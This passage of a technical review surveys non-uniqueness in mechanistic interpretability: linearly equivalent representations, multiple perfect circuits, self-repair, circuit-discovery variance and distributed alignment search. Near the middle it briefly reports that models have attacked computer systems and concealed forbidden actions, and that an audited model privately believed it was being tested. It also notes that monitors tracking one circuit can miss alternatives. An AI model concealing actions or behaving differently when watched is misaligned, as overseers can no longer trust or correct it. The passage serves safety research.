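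Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties equivalent models must share. For example, when a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", the part of the final embedding that determines the answer may, in some models, be a linear function, plus a constant, of the embedding of the text alone. A linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if asked. They prove that this property holds in all equivalent models or in none, provided that the directions involved affect the output, which the diversity condition guarantees. The theorem doesn't show that any particular model has the property.

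Parallel directions are another example. The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the subspace that affects the output, the two differences are parallel exactly when log(p(easy)/p(easiest)) is a fixed multiple of log(p(lucky)/p(luckiest)) in every context, so one could test for parallel directions there using only the model's outputs. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers also find parallel vectors in the full space, where the theorem doesn't require them, so something in the architecture or the training method must favour them.

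### When the outputs are only close

Separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log probability when outcomes come from the first distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

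A small case of their construction has four tokens, A to D, and two dimensions. The first model spaces the unembeddings of A, B, C and D evenly, in that order, around a circle of radius 10. When a token is the right answer, the embedding has length 1 and points towards that token's unembedding. The second model is the same except that B and C are swapped. Both models give the right token a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But the embeddings for A and C are opposite in the first model and perpendicular in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map relates the two sets of embeddings.

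The models assign the lowest probability to different wrong tokens, and the KL divergence gives almost no weight to such improbable outcomes. But their logits are a distance of 14 apart for each text. Doubling the radius doubles this distance but reduces the KL divergence to about 0.00000004.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) measures how close two models are by the average squared distance between their logits, after shifting each set of logits to have mean zero. If this distance is small compared with how much the logits vary across texts in every relevant direction, the models' embeddings must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees the same only if no token's probability falls below some τ, and the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier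 is at least 23 million. This makes the KL guarantee practically useless for language models unless the two models are almost identical.

Their experiments used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher classified artificial bird images, and a linear probe could read visual attributes such as crest colour from its embeddings with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the bird classes, but probes recovered the attributes only 6% of the time, against 3% for guessing. For students trained on the logits, the figure was between 72% and 75%. The students trained on KL divergence were also further from the teacher in KL divergence than the others, so this is not a clean test of the theorem. The experiments also did not include language models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma found that representations become closer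 to linearly equivalent as models and datasets grow, so training may produce more agreement than these bounds guarantee.

### Directions, layers and weights

The theorem resolves part of the ambiguity about steering vectors at the last layer. Adding v to the embedding changes the logit differences by Lᵀv, which under the diversity condition is zero only if v is zero. Two different steering vectors therefore never have the same effect on the full set of next-token probabilities, and each corresponds to exactly one vector in any equivalent model.

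"The direction of a concept" can still mean either the steering vector that changes the concept or the probe direction that reads it. If f = Af′, a steering vector v in the first model becomes A⁻¹v in the second, but a probe direction w becomes Aᵀw. In the example with embeddings (f₁, f₂) and (f₁ + f₂, f₂), adding (1, 0) increases f₁ in both models. The dot product with (1, 0) gives f₁ in the first model, but the second model requires the dot product with (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). A localization claim about a direction should therefore specify whether the direction is for reading or for writing.

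Researchers can estimate the map between two models by comparing their embeddings of the same texts, but this aligns the models only with each other. In the note *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) makes this point for image and text encoders whose representations are related by a rotation. In k dimensions, k suitable pairs determine the rotation between the two encoders, but no number of pairs can reveal a rotation applied to both. Finding the same direction in two aligned models therefore does not show which axes represent separate concepts.

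The theorem also places almost no constraints on the rest of the network. It treats f as a single function from text to embedding, and the two models may have different architectures and numbers of layers. One model could recall a fact in its third layer with two attention heads, and the other in its ninth with an MLP, while both produce the same final embedding for every text. An edit to the third layer of the first model might then have no counterpart in the third layer of the second.

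## Circuits in networks small enough to enumerate

Researchers who want to locate a behaviour in a language model's earlier layers have to intervene inside the network, because they can learn very little about those layers from the model's outputs. Many look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. In a large model they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, so finding one circuit that works doesn't show how many others would also work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks so small that they could test every subset.

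### Every circuit in an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. For each circuit, they deleted everything else and ran it on its own. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They found 85 perfect circuits, which are those with an error of zero.

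A hand-built network shows how several circuits can be perfect at once. Let two units in the first hidden layer compute

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Suppose all three units in the second layer compute the same value, h = ReLU(u₁ − 2u₂), which is 1 when XOR is true and 0 when it is false. The output is 0.6 times the sum of these units, and anything above 0.5 counts as "true". One unit is enough to bring the output to 0.6 when XOR is true, so a circuit can keep any one of the three, any two or all three, which gives seven perfect circuits.

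Deleting any one second-layer unit from the full network changes none of its answers, so an experimenter who deletes them one at a time may conclude that none of them matters. Each unit is also sufficient when it is the only one kept, so an experimenter who tests them this way may report the first one they tried as the single location of XOR.

### Reading the units as logic gates

A circuit specifies where a computation happens but not what each unit contributes to it. Méloux and colleagues therefore looked for a logic gate that matched each unit's activations. Matching requires a boundary above which an activation counts as 1, and often more than one boundary works. In the hand-built network, u₁ equals 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are 1, so it computes OR if the boundary is 0.5 and AND if the boundary is 1.5. The 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations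 each, or 45,543 in total.

The total overstates how much some of these readings differ. For one circuit in a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 readings. In all of them, one first-layer unit computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1), another computes NOR (true only if both inputs are 0), and both send their signals to the second layer. A particular second-layer unit computes "NAND or NOR" in one reading and copies NAND in another. These two functions give the same output on every input, because NAND is true whenever NOR is. If we count readings as the same when every unit has the same truth table, the 24 readings reduce to six. Those six still differ in substantial ways, such as which of two first-layer units computes NAND and which computes NOR.

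### Starting from an algorithm

Researchers can also work in the opposite order, choosing an algorithm and then searching for units that hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate by copying the chosen units' activations from one input to another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They call a mapping between steps and units perfect if this works every time, and minimal if it isn't a variant nested inside another mapping. In the first XOR network, they tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each.

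The result for the second network is more encouraging. The search covered 56 formulas for XOR, and the interventions excluded all but four, which had 12 perfect mappings between them. All 12 place AND or its negation in the middle unit of the first hidden layer, while OR or its negation can be in either of the other two units. Under this test, AND therefore has a single location in this network, although the location of OR and the choice of algorithm remain ambiguous. The result also bears on an ambiguity that the logic-gate search left open, since the middle unit computes NOR in half of the 24 readings.

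### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer to find out how the counts depend on size. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

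The circuit counts depend on a cutoff. A network with five units per layer has 40 connections, which form about a trillion subsets, so the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, which makes the counts lower bounds.

By contrast, when networks with three units per layer were trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. This is probably because a network with more to compute has fewer units to spare for duplicates. Language models are far wider than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the two trends give conflicting predictions about them.

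Better training did not remove the ambiguity. Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms but not the number of mappings for each. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had more readings, so the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

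Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. They could enumerate the circuits in its last few layers, which had three units each, but not in its early layers, which had 128 each. The last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each remains valid when combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

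XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so there are few chances to detect a wrong circuit. A task with more varied inputs might rule out most of the 85 circuits. The count might also change if circuits were isolated by replacing components with their average activations instead of deleting them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models but argue that anyone who believes this should explain why.

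### Backup heads and self-repair

Large models have some redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer while a language model recalled a fact caused another attention layer to increase its effect, compensating for the loss. Kevin Wang and co-authors had reported similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 small in 2022.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. It compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the head's output with its output on a different text. If the direct effect is 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed such self-repair, but it was usually incomplete,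 so ablating them still had a small effect.

All three duplicates in the hand-built network always contribute, but a backup head may contribute little until another head is removed. An experimenter who ablates heads one at a time can therefore underestimate the main head and miss the backup altogether. Whether the backup belongs to the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. The backup may be irrelevant to how the intact network produces an answer, even if the network needs it to produce that answer after an edit.

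### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers usually find circuits in language models with automated methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output, averages the estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest scores. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points between the original prompt and an altered one.

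Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary. They calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, without gradients. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection's importance depends heavily on the prompt. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

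They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: the name-completion task from the two-heads experiment, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, which involves completing a date range with a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number in at least one of them. When they found a circuit for each of 100 random resamples of the prompts, the average overlap was 0.561. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.799. The Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

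Méloux and colleagues point out that low overlap under resampling doesn't by itself prove that the problem has no unique answer. Their experiments with different settings on the same data are more informative. For the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration returned a circuit of 28 connections and another returned one of 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20.

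The name-completion results from the same model look similar but support a weaker conclusion. Two configurations returned circuits that shared only one connection, but both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Neither circuit explains the behaviour, so their small overlap does not show that the behaviour has two explanations.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a definition that separates these cases. A model has strong circuit non-uniqueness on a task if two circuits both come within a tolerance ε of the full model's performance and share few connections. Without the low-overlap requirement, adding one useless connection to a circuit would produce a "different" one. By this kind of standard, the two Greater-Than circuits count as alternatives only if the tolerance allows a circuit to disagree with the model about a fifth of the time.

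A circuit can also change because the capability has changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In all three models tested, the name-completion task had pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other variant's prompts. The model may have a separate mechanism for each variant. If so, both circuits could be correct, and it would be a mistake to expect a single circuit for the whole task.

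Larger units can make the answer more stable. In five models of GPT-2's design, He and colleagues found exactly one pair of attention heads sufficient for completing names. But a stable answer may be too general to be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of whole components with circuits of individual MLP neurons in five language models. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied between examples.

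### Choosing among the circuits

Preferring the smallest circuit does not always leave a single candidate. In the hand-built network, it narrows the seven circuits to three, each with one second-layer unit, but gives no basis for choosing among them. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than an entirely different one. In large networks the rule is hard to apply because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. The smallest sufficient circuit may also misdescribe the network, as it does in the hand-built example, where all three units contribute to the output.

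A stricter test requires evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. One candidate circuit keeps only one of the three second-layer units. When XOR is false, all three units are 0. Setting one of the excluded units to 1 raises the output to 0.6 and changes the answer, so that unit matters. The same happens whichever unit we exclude, so only the circuit with all three passes, which resolves the ambiguity.

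Any single layer has exactly one smallest set of units that determines the output. Suppose the units in a set A determine the output, and so do the units in a set B. Let x and y be two lists of activations that agree on the units A and B share. We can construct a third list that matches x on A and y on B. It produces the same output as x because they agree on A, and the same output as y because they agree on B. So x and y produce the same output, which means the shared units alone determine it. If two different sets were both as small as possible, the units they share would form an even smaller set that also determines the output, so there can be only one smallest set.

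The argument makes the strong assumptions that the experimenter can combine activations freely, even in ways that no input would produce, and that excluded units have no effect at all. In a language model, almost every unit has some small effect, so the exact rule might return nearly the whole layer. Tolerating small effects makes the answer ambiguous again. For example, if any one of three equally weak units can be left out, but not two, there are again three smallest sets.

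The rule also covers only one of the questions about location. It could exclude a backup head, because changing that head may have no effect while the main head is working. Excluding it is correct for a claim about how the intact network works, but someone who wants to remove the capability still needs to know about the backup.

### Treating equivalent interpretations as one

Another response is to accept that there are many circuits but deny that they are rival explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They propose a test that does not require anyone to write down the algorithm:

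1. Take two models that perform the same task, and create variants of each by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, this should be true about half the time.

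The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if the comparison is no better than a coin toss and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and created 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were. On the name-completion task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 model family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

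For the language models, the method creates variants by changing components that earlier studies placed outside the circuit. If those studies missed part of the circuit, some changes may alter the algorithm. Sun and Toneva's theorems also give weaker guarantees when a description is so general that very different networks satisfy it. The extreme case is "computes the right answer", which describes every successful network.

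The approach arrives at a unique interpretation by ignoring where in the network each step happens. Two networks can be equivalent even if they carry out the same step in different layers. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B had equivalent interpretations on the name-completion task, so a researcher could study the smaller model and apply the conclusions to the larger one, but would still have to find the step in the larger model before editing it.

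### Doing without a unique circuit

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic position, on which an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network. On this view, having 85 perfect circuits is not a problem, because more than one explanation can be useful. Some large interpretability teams have moved in this direction, mostly for reasons of usefulness. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

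A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. It now gives more weight to work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs may become a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these incidents. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors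 on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one translation method. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train both models together to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors then checked their findings with independent methods. As with any autoencoder, many descriptions might allow an equally good reconstruction, but for this use a description only has to suggest something that the auditors can test in another way.

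Non-uniqueness matters only for uses that need all members of the equivalence class rather than just one. One perfect circuit is enough to predict a network's answers on the tested kind of input, since every perfect circuit gives the same answers there. One is also enough to find leads for an investigation. Controlling a behaviour takes only one effective intervention, provided that someone has measured its effects on the full network. A claim about a particular unit can also survive if it holds in all the alternatives, as the claim about AND did in the 12 mappings.

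Predictions about new kinds of input are less reliable, because circuits that produce the same outputs on the tested inputs may produce different outputs on others. A monitor that tracks only one circuit could also miss the behaviour if the network produces it through another.

Certifying that a capability is absent is harder still, because the claim covers every circuit that could produce it. In the hand-built network, deleting two second-layer units destroys two perfect circuits, but the network still computes XOR with the third. An auditor can rule out remaining circuits in an 18-connection network by testing every subset of its connections. In a language model, an auditor who has ablated the only known circuit for a dangerous skill cannot check all the others. Even if the model no longer shows the skill in tests, a backup circuit may still be able to produce it on other prompts or after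 a little further training.

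## Finding a chosen variable in the activations

Méloux and colleagues searched an XOR network for units that hold the intermediate variables of two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings. In a language model, such a variable may be spread over thousands of units, so researchers usually search for a direction or subspace instead of a set of units.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose we think that a network adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. It adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens. To test whether some part of the network holds the carry, we need two inputs, called the base and the source:

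1. Take 27 + 64 = 91 as the base, where the carry is 1, and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, where the carry is 0.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if it used the source's carry. The answer is 81.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations in the chosen part.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations in that part with the recorded ones. Check whether the answer is now 81.

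This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. The expected answer here is neither 91 nor 29, so swapping a part that holds the source's whole answer would fail the test. IIA should be compared with a baseline. If base and source have the same carry in half of the pairs, a swap that has no effect is correct on all of those, so an IIA of 50% may be no evidence that the part holds the carry.

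### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced a way to search for such a subspace in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), rotates the axes of activation space and swaps only the first k of the rotated coordinates. Let h_b and h_s be the activations for the base and the source, and let the k columns of R be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The patched activations are

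h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The formula replaces the part of h_b that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest. DAS starts from a random R, runs the network with the patched activations and compares the output with the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make that answer more probable, while the network's weights stay frozen. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that were not used to train R.

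Rotating the columns of R within the subspace leaves RRᵀ unchanged, so DAS can at best identify the subspace, but not individual axes within it. The researcher also has to choose the subspace's dimension, k. A later version, Boundless DAS (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023), learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, so training also determines the dimension.

In the original experiments, DAS found subspaces that matched the algorithm perfectly for two variables, whether two items are equal and whether one word's meaning entails another's. However, Geiger and co-authors could divide the entailment subspace into parts that represented the identities of the words. The equality subspace did not divide this way. A subspace could therefore get a perfect score for "entailment" by storing the two words, with later layers comparing them.

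### Patches through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, objected that a subspace can pass the test even though the network does not normally use it. To see how, suppose a state has two coordinates and the output equals the second, so the first has no effect. The base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). Because the second coordinate is 0 in both states, swapping either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0.

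Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source exceeds the base by 1/√2 along v, so the patch adds

(1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5),

and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The difference between the two inputs came from the first coordinate, and the effect on the output came from the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

Their own example is a network with three hidden units that passes its input x straight through to the output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. To patch from x = 5 into x = 1, we can swap the third unit, which gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Both directions work for every pair of inputs. So does any direction v of length 1 for which

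(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) = 1,

and infinitely many directions satisfy this equation. Perfect IIA leaves all of them in the equivalence class.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between a faithful and an illusory direction is artificial in this toy network. If we rotate the hidden layer, (1, 1, 0)/√2 can become the coordinate that carries x, while one of the other two becomes disconnected and the other dormant. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

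Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The variable was whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in layers 9 to 11, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. That MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so changes to its hidden activations along at least 2,304 dimensions do not change its output. They used DAS to find one direction in these hidden activations and another in the activations passed from layer 8 to layer 9. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference was gone on average.

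| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One DAS direction in the activations between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping everything in the MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping a single direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. In a similar test, the direction between layers kept most of its effect, at 127.5%. The same search method found one location that looks genuine and one that doesn't, and nothing in its training objective indicated a problem with the second.

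### Two standards of success

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for disconnected parts would also reject the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the remainder alone gives an output of only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect.

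This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and both remainders lie on the same line. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. Neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot serve as a general definition of an illusion.

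They argue more broadly that the activations produced by real inputs usually vary along some directions that later layers don't read, and that a faithful representation may also vary along such directions. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model solves 91.6% of the task, so they regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, compared with around 85% in the work on Boundless DAS. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer. For example, three components that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer, even if none could do so alone.

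Wu and colleagues count a localization as successful when swaps produce the algorithm's answers nearly all the time, which makes the algorithm a faithful account of the network under those swaps. Makelov and colleagues also require the effect to run through a path that the intact network uses. In the toy network, infinitely many directions meet the first standard, while only the third unit is meant to meet the second. The first standard is enough for someone who wants to control the variable, but not for someone who wants to know how the network normally computes its answer. A low IIA also doesn't explain why one direction in GPT-2's MLP had an effect that the whole MLP lacked.

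### Maps without restrictions

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace, which would be wrong for a variable stored as an angle around a circle. One remedy is to replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function φ, called an alignment map. The researcher applies φ to both sets of activations, swaps the chosen coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to the result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

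- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption sounds demanding, but they prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability one.

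The proof builds a φ that works like a lookup table. Inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can ensure that no two vectors share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then determines the whole input, and with it every variable of the algorithm. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs creates a hybrid that no input would produce. The algorithm specifies an answer for the hybrid, and φ⁻¹ can map the hybrid to any unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer. For the addition problems above, φ⁻¹ would map it to a vector for which the network outputs 81. The network need not compute the carry, because the alignment map supplies it. Unrestricted functions make nonlinear ICA ambiguous in much the same way.

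### Trained and random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing flexibility to test whether gradient descent would find a lookup table, which the theorem doesn't show. In the first task, networks with three hidden layers of 16 units decided whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, IIA for the two intermediate comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence for a particular layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

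For one algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable and computes everything else from that variable, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on 1,000 examples, IIA exceeded 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55%. The map probably lacked the capacity to memorize that many examples.

They then tested name completion in the Pythia language models, swapping half of the coordinates in a middle layer. The variable was the order in which the names recur. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while those with 160 and 410 million do. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of about 100% on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training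 step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had an almost perfect IIA at every checkpoint from the start. The IIA of rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

The training and test sentences for these maps were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the nonlinear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well. The success on random weights therefore seems to have depended on memorizing names.

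Another experiment supplies a known answer. If A, B and C are true-or-false statements, then

(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C).

The two sides describe different algorithms with identical outputs. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use the left-hand algorithm and to store its intermediate values in chosen units of the second layer. Using rotations, they then found almost perfect IIA for that algorithm and about 75% for the right-hand one. In networks trained on the right-hand algorithm, rotations gave an IIA of about 65% for the left-hand one. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms had almost the same IIA in both sets of networks.

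### Why the class of maps matters

DAS can show that some map in a class V aligns a given algorithm with a given layer. We learn about location from this result only if V is restricted enough that the search for a map could fail. If V contains every invertible function, the theorem guarantees a map for every algorithm and every suitable layer, so finding one teaches us nothing about the particular network. If V contains only rotations, there may be no such map, as was nearly the case for the wrong algorithm in the last experiment.

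The restriction on the search must also suit the way the network stores the variable. A search limited to rotations may miss a variable stored in a curved form, while a more flexible search may find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and never agreed on how powerful the classifier should be, since a sufficiently powerful one can learn the property by itself.

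### Linear maps can also invent variables

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for preferring linear maps by proving that invertible linear maps can also align a network with an algorithm it doesn't implement. This requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups by some property, and another, which can be unrelated to the first, that steers the output. The two groups must be compact enough, and far enough apart, along the first direction.

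Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are", and we test the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects need "is" and feminine subjects need "are". The model's state has two coordinates. The first is the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and the second determines the verb, with "are" for positive values. All the subjects are singular, so "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). A patch along one direction can turn at most half of a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" therefore raises the second coordinate from −1 to at most 0, which is not enough for "are".

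An invertible linear map has no such limit. We can describe each state (g, n) by z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g. "The man" has z₂ = 1. Changing z₁ to 1 while keeping z₂ gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model writes "are". Swapping in the other direction gives n = −5 and "is". Both swaps between the genders fit the nonsensical rule, although gender has no effect on the verb in this model. A rotation would also succeed if the gender difference were larger. The paper proves a version of the theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

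The experiments used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the gender of a subject control the number of the verb. The more worrying case was the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. A benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable, but rotations alone could not find it. Adding the two-coordinate linear map made it possible to find a direction that changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts.

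To check whether this direction was genuine, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but only movement along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own answers. Removing both dimensions reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. The same kind of map could also make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which never happens in school addition. The direction that passed the interchange test is therefore a poor candidate for the location of the carry, though the model may still represent the carry in some other form, and self-repair could hide part of the effect of removing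 the dimensions.

### Attempts to narrow the candidates

The simplest safeguard is to test on new data, which can expose a lookup table, as the experiment with separate names shows. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also requires a linear map to hold across a declared set of environments and interventions. This makes a claim more specific and easier to refute, but it may still leave more than one possible location. In the three-unit network, every input produces activations of the form (x, 0, x), so the infinitely many directions that pass the test on one set of inputs also pass it on every other set.

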